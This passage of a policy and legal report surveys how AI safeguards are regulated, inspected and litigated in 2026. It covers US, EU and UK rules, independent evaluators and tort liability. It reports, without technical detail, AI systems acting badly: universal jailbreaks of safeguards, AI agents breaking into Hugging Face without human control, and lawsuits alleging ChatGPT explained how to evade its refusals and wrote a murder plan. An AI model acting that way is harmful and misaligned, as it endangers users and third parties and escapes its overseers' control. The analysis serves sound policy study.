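| Set up its own team to watch over model safety | End of December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and timetable for technical controls | End of December 2026 |
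| Bring in minimum internal standards for the controls | End of January 2027 |
| Try to convene an independent board committee that will check compliance | End of January 2027 |

The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Each company hires its own auditor, so an auditor who wants to keep the contract has a reason to be lenient. The controls also mainly target models that get out of control. The White House wants the controls to ensure that models do not access systems "in unexpected ways", as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. An auditor could apparently check these controls without testing whether users can jailbreak the models.

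Reports differ on whether the accord will become law. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the White House is considering giving it legal force, while Duball writes that Trump still opposes federal legislation and that Congress is deadlocked. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called the accord a start.

### Using consumer law

Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with bad actors. Duball noticed that he left out the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law and was already investigating. In mid-October, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an inquiry it began that summer. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Later that month, it demanded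 testimony from Anthropic executives. It told Axios that people at other AI companies had received such demands too (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices without a new AI law. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that customers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. A developer that advertises strong safeguards must therefore describe them accurately, while one that never promised them is hard to accuse of deception. The deception rule covers claims like Anthropic's figure of over 1,000 hours of testing without a universal jailbreak, nearly all of which were spent on another model. Nobody has reported that the FTC is examining that claim, and a subpoena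 would only request evidence, without finding that the company broke the law.

The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first offence of this kind. It typically obtains an order requiring the company to make changes, and can seek penalties if the company violates it. Such orders can be severe. In 2021, one required the photo-storage company Everalbum to delete models it had trained on customers' pictures without proper consent. Anthropic has warned investors that the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

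### California, New York and the European Union

Consumer law can punish a false promise but doesn't require a company to make one. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, does. New York's RAISE Act follows it closely, and the European Union's AI Act goes further:

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | European Union, AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
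| Main duty | Publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and follow it | Much the same | Test the model, including by adversarial testing, and reduce systemic risks |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Who checks | State emergency office receives reports; attorney general sues | New office in the financial regulator; attorney general sues | European Commission's AI Office |
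| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Power to halt a model | None | None | Commission can demand restriction, withdrawal or recall |

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that lawmakers may lock in rules that don't work if they act early, or leave the public exposed if they wait. California's SB 53 responds to this problem by letting companies design their own safeguards, making them disclose the evidence, and giving public bodies the means to check it. The study calls the law a critical first step, but finds that California needs more capacity to evaluate models and has to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Officials still have to decide which companies to cover,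 how detailed the published plans should be and how to sort the incident reports. Several contributors to the study have since changed jobs, one to the state emergency office that receives those reports, one to Anthropic and one to OpenAI.

The law's definitions matter more than its penalties for safeguards against misuse. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The danger must also take one of a few forms, such as expert help with a biological weapon. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight, so a jailbreak that helps a criminal break into the administrator's server falls outside the definition. A jailbreak that has not yet hurt anyone is generally not a reportable incident, so Amazon's discovery in June would probably not have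 triggered a report to California.

The law also holds each company to its own plan, which gives companies a reason to promise less. A developer is much less likely to violate its plan if the plan describes a pause as a goal rather than a commitment. SB 53 reduces this incentive by requiring the company to publish and justify any important change to its plan within 30 days. The $1 million penalty is small, equal to about 12 minutes of revenue at Anthropic's 2026 pace. A company would probably lose more money from customers leaving if a lawsuit exposed a false safety claim.

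New York's legislature first passed a stronger bill that would have banned developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The version the governor agreed to dropped this ban and largely adopted California's approach. Ziosi reports that Illinois has adopted a similar framework. Trump ordered federal agencies in December 2025 to contest state AI regulation, and a federal challenge could still weaken all of these laws.

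The EU's duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The AI Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A developer can show that it complies by following the Code of Practice, published in July 2025. The code's safety chapter covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. A developer that signs the chapter agrees to assess these risks before release, report the results to the AI Office and, in most cases, bring in independent evaluators. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, so it must show another way that it meets the same duties.

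Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models itself or have experts test them, and impose fines. Developers of models that were on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A 3% fine on the $33.2 billion that Anthropic earned in nine months of 2026 would be about $1 billion. The Commission's power to require a recall is the closest existing match for the legal process that Anthropic asked for in June.

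### Britain's tester without powers

The UK's AISI is one of the most experienced testers, but no UK law gives it authority over developers. In *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, the House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praised AISI's work and pointed out that it is not a regulator. The committee wrote that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to a model before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a company disagree about safety.

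The committee listed ten gaps in British law. Three concern the powers an inspector would need: a legal right of access to models, independent verification of companies' safety claims, and a power to restrict or halt deployment. Others include weak safeguards for releases that cannot be undone, such as open weights, and the lack of any agreed level of acceptable risk. The committee also proposed a legal duty on developers to prevent harm.

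AISI could not check the final version of GPT-5.5's safeguards, and it was still extending its jailbreak of Fable 5 when Anthropic put the model on sale. In a House of Lords exchange recorded in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a peer raised the Fable 5 case and asked for AISI to have the power to delay or prevent a launch. The minister confirmed that AISI had tested the models. In April, AI minister Kanishka Narayan had said that the government wants the vast majority of AI systems regulated where people use them, with AISI supplying evidence, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That policy suits a hospital's diagnostic tool, which has a health regulator, but it suits a general-purpose model less well because no regulator is responsible for all its uses. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*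 (2026), found that no single body coordinates British regulation of AI.

A British power to halt would have limited reach because, as the committee acknowledges, most leading developers are American or Chinese. Britain could keep a model off its own market but not stop its release elsewhere. Compulsion might also make developers less open. OpenAI gave AISI its exact policies and the reasoning of its monitoring model, but a company under a legal order might supply only what the order requires. The committee wants to protect voluntary cooperation and back it with legal powers.

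### Whether testing should be compulsory

In December 2026, Microsoft went further than the committee's diagnosis and called for governments to test the most advanced models before release under a legal mandate. Qualified private assessors would examine models that pose less risk. Microsoft also wants legislatures to decide in advance what officials may do if a test goes badly. The options would range from requesting information and more safeguards to limiting computing power or strengthening public control. If such a range of options had been in place in June, the Commerce Department could have chosen a milder step than an order that cut off everyone's access to Fable 5.

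Microsoft would apply the duty only to "frontier-defining" models. That would spare small companies, but the duty may also fall more often on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google than on Microsoft.

Anthropic also supports compulsory testing and a government power to block dangerous models, according to Yicai. OpenAI wants one federal standard to replace state laws, and its policy chief, Chris Lehane, has suggested that a few states pass similar laws first so that Congress can adopt the result. Google prefers voluntary audits, verified by an independent body that industry backs and the federal government supervises. Meta and Nvidia, which favour open-weight models, oppose early restrictions on the models themselves because they expect such restrictions to leave the market to a few companies with closed models. Microsoft joined them in that argument over the summer, which is compatible with its December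 proposal only if the testing duty exempts most open models.

The usual case against a mandate is that rules slow innovation and soon go out of date. House Speaker Mike Johnson said, for example, that technical progress had made the principles in an earlier congressional report on AI obsolete. Trump argues that outsiders have great difficulty examining such complex models. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute calls the September accord's path towards self-regulation "in many ways a positive step" but notes that it leaves questions unanswered. Trump's argument is the weakest of these, because AISI has repeatedly examined such models and found serious flaws within hours.

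A more practical difficulty is deciding what result the test should require. AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested by the end of 2025, so a law that allowed no such jailbreaks would stop every release. Requiring companies only to run the test would not prevent any. Legislators would have to choose a tolerable level of risk, such as the minimum expert effort needed to get past the safeguards for each kind of harm, and revise it as attacks improve. This is hard to do well, but companies already make the same choice when they release a model, usually without publishing it.

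### Inspectors whom companies let in

Until such a law exists, most inspection depends on the developer's consent. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had received access similar to an employee's. In November, OpenAI announced its own arrangement in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms differ from one another and from those of government testers:

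| Inspector | Access and scope | What the developer can remove or delay | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with employee-like access | Can require narrow redactions | METR publishes; Anthropic has no veto |
| Anthropic's other evaluators | Less access | Varies | More limited rights |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Each within a scope agreed with OpenAI | Can redact confidential information and ask for delays | Each assessor publishes independently |
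| AISI | Negotiated for each model; has included models without safeguards | Depends on the agreement | Has published successful jailbreaks |
| NSA, under the June order | Up to 30 days with a covered model; hacking ability only | Confidentiality terms protect the developer | Classified, though officials may share results with developers and researchers |

METR's terms at Anthropic appear to be the strongest in the private sector. An inspector who isn't limited to an agreed scope may find problems that nobody thought to include in one, and a company without a veto cannot suppress the findings. OpenAI has given access to more organisations, which brings a wider range of methods, but an agreed scope can leave out subjects that are awkward for the company. Delaying a report can matter as much as redacting it, because a report on a model's weaknesses that appears after its successor has gone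 on sale is too late to help customers decide whether to buy.

Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom US regulators station inside large banks. The comparison overstates METR's power, because a bank cannot send its examiners away and their regulator can order it to change its practices. METR cannot give such orders, and Anthropic could presumably end the arrangement. However, METR is better placed in one respect, since bank examiners' findings are normally confidential.

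These inspectors may also do little for the safeguards that users try to get around. METR is best known for measuring how well models work on their own, Apollo for studying deceptive behaviour, and Transluce and Goodfire for methods of understanding what models do and why. That work helps show whether a developer can control its model. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, more directly test whether a stranger with an account can extract a weapons protocol. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), argues that the public should not have to rely on faith in institutions where verifiable evidence is possible. By that standard, a redacted report from an invited inspector clearly improves on a company's own summary, but readers still cannot verify it.

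### Researchers who test without an invitation

Anyone with an account can look for jailbreaks, but the law only partly protects those who do. The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read it narrowly, holding that someone who is allowed to use a system does not commit this crime just by using it for a forbidden purpose, but may commit it by entering a part that is off limits. Prosecution therefore seems unlikely for a researcher who sends a jailbreak through an ordinary account, because the service is open to them, although the courts have not settled how the statute applies to jailbreaks.

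Since 2022, the Justice Department has also told its prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. That policy is weaker than a law because the department can withdraw it and it doesn't stop a company from suing. It covers the search for security flaws, and a model's dangerous advice may not count as one. The June order tells prosecutors to prioritize break-ins that involve AI, so a researcher testing whether a jailbroken model can really hack a server should use one they own or have permission to attack.

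Researchers who test safeguards are more likely to lose their accounts than to be prosecuted. Developers' terms generally forbid attempts to bypass safeguards, and the monitoring that catches attackers also catches researchers. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues therefore asked companies to promise not to sue good-faith researchers, and not to suspend them without an independent review. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice similarly agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators who follow certain rules, such as leaving users' data alone and disclosing flaws responsibly. This helps evaluators who have been granted access under the code, but may not help researchers who never applied. SB 53 protects some of a developer's employees when they report dangers, but has no equivalent protection for outsiders.

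A bounty programme gives a researcher permission to test a model, and perhaps payment, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that the weapons-related programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic require confidentiality in return. Secrecy is reasonable while a jailbreak still works, because publishing it would help attackers. But if the secrecy has no end date, the public may never learn how long the company took to fix the problem, or whether it fixed it at all. Many jailbreaks work on more than one company's models, and a researcher who accepts one developer's terms may be unable to warn the others, depending on the agreement's wording.

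## Who answers for harm that gets past the safeguards

A fine under California's SB 53 goes to the state, not to the people a misused model has injured. To recover their losses, they usually have to sue somebody. Suppose a criminal jailbreaks a model, gets it to write an exploit and destroys the data on the administrator's server. This is residual harm, meaning harm that occurs although safeguards were in place, and six parties might end up paying for it:

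| Party | Why it might pay | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| User who got past the safeguards | Chose to cause the harm | Often unidentified, abroad or without money |
| Deployer of the product the user misused | Chose the model and what it could do | Relied on the developer's safeguards |
| Host | Ran the model and could have cut off the account | May not know who sent the requests |
| Developer | Built the model and most of its safeguards | Can argue that the criminal caused the harm |
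| Insurer | Sold a policy to the victim or to one of the companies | The policy may exclude AI or have a low limit |
| The public | Pays for emergency services, health care and disaster relief | Governments rarely compensate a hacked company |

If none of them pays, the administrator's employer bears the loss.

### What contracts settle in advance

The companies divide part of the cost among themselves by contract before anyone sues. A developer's terms of use usually limit how much the developer owes a customer. OpenAI's consumer terms, for example, have capped its liability at $100 or the customer's fees for the previous 12 months, whichever is greater.

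Contracts between businesses add indemnities, in which one company promises to pay the other's damages and legal costs if an outsider sues. Developers commonly give one for copyright claims over a model's output. In return, customers often promise to cover the developer if their own breach of the usage rules leads to a lawsuit. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic told investors about uncapped indemnities. Without a cap, an indemnity can cost the company that gives it far more than the contract earned.

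If the criminal worked through a travel company's assistant, the travel company might have to compensate the employer and then try to recover the money from the developer. Its claim would be weak if it had broken the developer's rules by letting the assistant run code. The employer never accepted anybody's terms, so it is not bound by a liability cap that binds the travel company, and it can sue any of the companies for its full loss.

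### What a stranger has to prove

In a negligence claim, the employer must prove that the developer owed it a duty of reasonable care, that the developer failed to take that care, and that this failure caused damage that the law compensates. Each is difficult for a victim of misuse to prove.

Courts seldom require a company to protect strangers from criminals. They make exceptions if the company's own conduct increased the danger, or if it has a special relationship with the criminal or the victim. In *Tarasoff* (1976), for example, California's Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person must take reasonable steps to protect that person. The type of loss also matters, and victims of a cyberattack may recover less than victims of a bombing, because American negligence law readily compensates bodily injury and damaged property but usually not a stranger's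 purely financial loss, and courts disagree about whether lost data counts as property.

Under product liability law, a seller can be liable for a defect however careful it was, and injured bystanders can sue as well as customers. The defect can be in the product's manufacture, design or warnings. In California, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. Under the second test, once the victim shows that the design caused the injury, the company has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. This helps victims of AI misuse considerably, because the developer holds most of the evidence about its safeguards.

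### Whether a model is a product

These rules apply only if a model, or the app around it, is a product. The leading American ruling on this question is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI, its founders and Google in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She argued that the app had made him dependent on its chatbots and did not adequately protect children.

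Character Technologies' main defence was that the US Constitution protects its chatbots' words as speech. Outside court, it said the user had rewritten some of the chatbot's replies to make them explicit. In May 2025, the judge let most of the case proceed. According to the law firm Winston & Strawn, she held that the app is a product if the alleged defect comes from its design and not from the ideas or expressions within it.

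The distinction between design and expression is useful, but some cases fall on both sides. A missing age check is clearly design, and a chatbot's opinion is expression. A jailbroken answer with instructions for a weapon is both, since the text expresses information and a missing classifier let it through. Claimants can describe almost any harmful answer as a failure to stop it. Developers can reply that American courts have refused to treat a book's contents as a product. In 1991, a federal appeals court rejected a claim by people who had fallen seriously ill after relying on a mushroom guide. But a publisher prints the same book for everyone and cannot watch people read it, whereas a developer's system writes each answer for one user and can stop partway through. The comparison with a book is therefore weak for claims about safeguards, though it may have some force for claims about the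 text itself.

According to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), *Garcia* extends to chatbots an approach courts developed in cases about addictive social media features. No appeals court reviewed the ruling. The defendants agreed to settle *Garcia* and several similar cases in January 2026, and the court filings contained no settlement terms or admission of liability (Fortune, 2026). The judge then dismissed *Garcia* (Mealey's, *Family Settles AI Chatbot Negligence Suit Against Character Technologies*, 2026). Other courts may follow her reasoning, but they don't have to. Calvert (2026), in *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, therefore expects a long period of litigation.

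### When the user got around the safeguards

*Raine v. OpenAI* raises the question of circumvention more directly. Matthew and Maria Raine sued in August 2025 over the death by suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had discussed his suicidal thoughts with ChatGPT for months. Their *First Amended Complaint* makes seven claims, including defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. They say OpenAI could have ended the conversations automatically. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the complaint alleges that the company used such technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for self-harm. If that is right, the precaution would have taken little extra work, because OpenAI already had the technology.

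In its formal answer in November 2025, OpenAI blamed misuse and unauthorised use of ChatGPT. It said its terms forbid bypassing safeguards, using the service for self-harm, and use by minors without a parent's consent. It also said ChatGPT had directed Adam to sources of help more than 100 times. The family alleges that ChatGPT itself indicated how to avoid its refusals. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says the complaint quoted selectively from chats that need more context, and does not repeat the misuse argument.

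No court has decided whether OpenAI is right. In February 2026, the Superior Court of California joined *Raine* with 11 other cases against OpenAI and stayed them all until a judge took charge (*Order Re: Petition for Coordination*, 2026). OpenAI supported the move and the Raines opposed it. By July there were about two dozen such suits, and lawyers expected 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* reported on 1 December that the families were still pursuing their cases in San Francisco.

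In California, misuse of a product defeats a claim completely only if it was so extraordinary that the company could not reasonably have foreseen it. Developers will find this hard to show for jailbreaks in general, because they ban jailbreaks in their terms, pay people to find them and publish how often they succeed. A developer has a better argument if it tested thoroughly and the particular technique was new.

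**Does the user's breach relieve the developer of liability?** Courts sometimes treat a later deliberate act, especially a crime, as the only legal cause of an injury, but many American courts do not if the defendant carelessly failed to guard against that very act. A hotel with broken locks cannot escape liability because a burglar committed the crime. By the same reasoning, a developer that adds a safeguard to stop criminals can hardly argue that a criminal's act ended its responsibility. Developers can cite *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which the Supreme Court refused to hold social networks liable for an Islamic State attack merely because the group had used their services. But that case concerned a law against assisting terrorists, and the networks had not written anything for the attackers.

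The user's breach can still reduce what the developer pays. Suppose a jury puts the employer's loss at $10 million and finds the criminal 80% responsible and the developer 20%. If each pays only its own share, the developer pays $2 million, and the employer will probably never recover the other $8 million. If the two are jointly liable, the employer can collect all $10 million from the developer. California generally applies joint liability to financial losses and separate shares to pain and suffering. An injured stranger has broken no terms, but when the user is also the victim, as in *Raine*, a jury can reduce the award for the user's own fault. It may expect less care from a distressed teenager than from an adult.

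A known but unfixed weakness should affect who answers for the harm, but how much depends on what the developer knew. Every developer knows from testing that its safeguards have some weakness, so if general knowledge were enough, releasing any leading model would be negligent. But once a developer learns of a specific technique, as Anthropic did when Amazon reported its jailbreak of Fable 5, a court can ask how serious the weakness is, how long a repair would take, and what the developer could do in the meantime. Taking two weeks to train a classifier seems easy to defend. Deciding that a finding needs no repair is riskier, because if someone then uses the technique to cause harm, that decision will be the victim's best evidence. A conscious decision to ignore a serious danger can also lead to punitive damages.

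On the day *Raine* was filed, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. The statement came four months after Adam Raine's death, so it does not prove what the company knew while he was using ChatGPT.

Liability for known weaknesses might tempt companies not to look for them. Courts partly counter this by considering what a company should have known as well as what it did know, so a failure to test may be grounds for negligence. Federal courts also generally bar victims from using a later repair as proof that the earlier product was defective, so a developer can fix a jailbreak without admitting fault.

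### Injured third parties

Several suits come from people who were not using the model, or from their families. The heirs of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman in Connecticut whose son killed her and then himself, sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2025. They alleged that ChatGPT had intensified the son's paranoid delusions and directed them at his mother (Fortune, 2025). The son's estate sued separately in federal court. OpenAI argued that the second suit was improper, but a judge let it continue, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The judge ruled only on whether both cases could run at once, not on whether OpenAI was at fault.

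In another group of cases, a safeguard allegedly detected the danger but did not prevent the harm. Families of people shot at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026 filed seven suits in San Francisco. They say OpenAI's systems had flagged the attacker's account for "gun violence activity and planning" and that the company was negligent in not telling the authorities (Michigan Public, 2026). The duty they claim resembles the therapist's duty in *Tarasoff*, although a therapist knows the patient and the threatened person, while a developer may have only an account name and a general threat.

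OpenAI has a stronger defence where it had no such warning. In the case over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, it argues that it could not have known what the attacker planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Courts might base liability on what the company actually knew, but a duty that begins only when the company flags an account would give companies a reason to flag fewer accounts. A duty to report every alarm would be worse, because most alarms are false and the police would mainly receive reports about harmless people. A duty to report threats that trained staff have reviewed and found credible would avoid most of both problems.

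A court can also act before an injury. In April 2026, a woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. OpenAI had suspended his account the day before. The judge ordered that the account stay blocked and that her lawyers receive his chat logs, as Bloomberg Government reported in *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. A block on one account is easy to order and puts almost no burden on the developer, but the man could still use another company's model.

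Allegations about the help a model gave are becoming more specific. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes a suit alleging that ChatGPT reinforced a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband, then wrote her a "personalized plan" to kill him and avoid getting caught. If the logs match this account, OpenAI could not easily describe the answer as general information she might have found anywhere.

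### The price of a precaution

Most of these cases involve the question of whether the developer should have done more. American courts often approach it with a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. Omitting a precaution is negligent if the precaution costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent:

*B* < (*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *L*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the chances of harm without it and with it, and *L* is the size of the harm.

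Suppose a safeguard would cost $20 million a year and would cut the yearly chance of a $10 billion harm from 1% to 0.5%. The expected saving is

(0.01 − 0.005) × $10 billion = $50 million

This is two and a half times the cost, so omitting the safeguard looks negligent. The safeguard would be worth buying if it cut the chance by more than 0.2 percentage points. However, *B* should include everyone's costs, not just the developer's. If the safeguard also blocked harmless work worth $35 million to users, *B* would be $55 million, and the developer could reasonably omit the safeguard.

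The probabilities are very hard to prove, because nobody has a record of many similar companies with and without the safeguard. The chance of ten years without a disaster is about 90% if the yearly risk is 1%, and about 95% if it is 0.5%, so a decade without one would hardly distinguish the two risks. By the rule of three, it would take about 300 years without a disaster to establish that the yearly risk was below 1%. Red-team results do not measure how many people will try to get past the safeguard, so they cannot settle the matter either. If the victim's expert says the safeguard cuts the risk by half a percentage point and the developer's expert says a tenth of a point, the expected saving is $50 million by the first estimate and $10 million by the second, and the two experts reach opposite conclusions.

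A victim who proves that the developer was negligent can still lose on causation. A civil claimant normally has to show that the precaution would more likely than not have prevented the injury. If a safeguard would have cut the risk of a disaster from 1% to 0.5%, it would have prevented half of the disasters. The chance that it would have stopped any particular one is then exactly 50%, which is not enough, so the developer would owe nothing. Logs can provide better evidence if they record how the criminal got through, because an expert can then add the missing safeguard, repeat the attack and see whether it still works. Victims therefore have a strong interest in the 30 days of traffic that Anthropic keeps for its most capable models, and zero data retention is a problem for them as well as for monitoring.

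### When the harm exceeds the company's assets

A company cannot pay more than it has, and its shareholders normally lose only what they invested. Suppose the developer in the example has assets of $1 billion. A $10 billion disaster would bankrupt it, but from its own point of view the loss is only $1 billion. The safeguard then saves it an expected

0.005 × $1 billion = $5 million

for $20 million, so a company that considered only its own money would not buy it. It would need assets of at least $4 billion before the threat of liability made the safeguard worthwhile. The other $9 billion of harm would fall on the victims and the public.

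Insurance can fill part of this gap. It also gives an outside party a reason to inspect the safeguards, since an insurer that expects to pay for jailbreaks will charge more for weak protection. But insurers must be willing to sell the cover, and since January 2026 American insurers have been able to use standard clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. The head of cyber insurance at the insurer Liberty called Anthropic's warning to investors about uninsurable catastrophes "a signal" (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO warning on AI catastrophe risk is “a signal”*). Even much smaller losses can exceed a policy, as when Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

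### Suing before the disaster

Asking a court to prevent a catastrophe makes sense if no one could pay for it afterwards. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks a court order, not damages. According to Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026), the plaintiffs want the court to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models.

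They rely on a California law against unfair business practices and argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance. Their evidence is largely the companies' own statements, including Anthropic's warning about insurance and its chief executive's estimate of a 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". They also cite incidents in which AI agents acted without human control, including the July break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI discovered only days later.

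The law requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property. The non-profits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the danger. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so this part of the case has some legal support. The order they want is harder to justify. The judge would have to decide which models are too advanced and then supervise five of the world's largest AI developers, while developers elsewhere carried on. The lawyers in Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* were already sceptical about such suits in September. An executive's warning is good evidence that the company foresaw a danger, but it doesn't prove that any particular practice is unlawful.

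Some states have asked for narrower orders. Florida sued OpenAI in June over ChatGPT's safety and asked the court in September to stop the company from developing new models without outside oversight. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reported in November that the judge had not yet ruled on this request. On 14 October, eight more states filed separate suits with the same lawyers and long identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). These states seek financial penalties, and a ban on self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that the models share human values. A court could more easily supervise Florida's condition, because it can check whether an outside inspector exists but has no accepted way to test whether a model shares human values.

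### New rules in Europe, Britain and the United States

The European Union has settled one of the questions that *Garcia* left open. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person does not have to prove fault. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose evidence, and it can presume a defect if the developer refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. The directive no longer lets countries cap a producer's total liability.

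Under the directive, a third party's act, such as a jailbreak, does not reduce what the developer owes the victim if a defect in the product also contributed to the damage. A developer that still controls its product through updates can be liable for defects that appear after the sale. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the developer's control becomes liable as its manufacturer. This would include a person who removes the safeguards from an open-weight model and supplies the result commercially. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into its own product is liable for defects in it.

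The directive would not help the administrator's employer, because only natural persons can claim and damage to data used for professional purposes does not count. The distinction between design and content may matter again for victims of dangerous answers, since under the directive's preamble information is not a product. Courts will have to decide whether a model that gives instructions for a weapon is defective software or merely a source of information.

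A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to prove fault and causation in claims the product rules don't cover. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement. Companies that suffer losses from AI misuse therefore still depend on each country's negligence law.

Britain has not adopted the new European rules. Its Consumer Protection Act of 1987 imposes strict liability for products but does not clearly cover software that a customer uses online, and the Law Commission began a review of product liability in 2025. The House of Commons' business committee proposed a duty to prevent harm, which would give courts a standard for what a careful developer must do. The duty alone would not entitle injured people to compensation, because under English law a person injured by a breach of statutory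 duty can sue only if Parliament meant to allow it. A recommendation on redress would need to include a right to sue and a way to enforce judgments against developers based abroad.

The AI LEAD Act, a bipartisan US Senate bill introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products under federal law and limit developers' power to contract out of liability. The RISE Act, introduced three months earlier, would instead protect developers from some claims when professionals such as doctors use their systems, provided that the developers publish information about how their models work. Under a California law in force since January 2026, a company that develops or uses AI cannot avoid liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously.

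### Four ways to allocate the loss

These laws and proposals combine four approaches. The first, fault-based liability, makes a developer pay only if it was careless. This is fair to a company that took every reasonable precaution, and it rewards investment in safeguards up to the point where they stop being worth the cost. The best objection is that victims can seldom prove what would have been reasonable, because the developer knows the false-positive rates, the unfixed jailbreaks and the cost of each safeguard, while the victim knows only the result. Disclosure rules reduce this disadvantage, but suing a large developer remains expensive.

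Under strict liability, a developer pays for harm from its model whether or not it took reasonable care. It decides for itself which precautions are worthwhile, and courts don't have to estimate whether the risk was 1% or 0.5%. Strict liability also encourages developers to limit how widely they offer a dangerous ability, a decision that courts would rarely examine under negligence. The main objection is that, when an ability has both harmful and beneficial uses, the developer would pay for all the harm its model helps to cause but collect only part of the benefit, since a patched server protects many people who never pay for the model. The developer might therefore refuse server administrators' questions more often, or leave security work altogether. Full strict liability might also amount to a ban on releasing open-weight models, because their developers cannot repair or monitor downloaded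 copies.

A safe harbour protects a company from liability if it has followed an approved standard. This gives developers a clear target and a reason to accept outside inspection. But a standard describes known attacks, and attackers look for others. A company that passed last year's test could leave a new weakness open and keep its protection, and victims would lose the right to challenge that protection. This objection is weaker if compliance only creates a presumption of reasonable care, which a victim can rebut with evidence that the company knew of a weakness and did not fix it.

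Compulsory insurance addresses the problem of a developer with too few assets to pay for the harm it causes. In the earlier example, a company with $1 billion would have to buy cover for the remaining $9 billion, and an insurer that priced the policy accurately would charge $45 million a year less if the company installed the $20 million safeguard. But insurers have no history of AI catastrophes from which to set a price. If they set it too low, they subsidise risky development, and if they set it too high or refuse to sell, they effectively ban developers that need the cover from operating.

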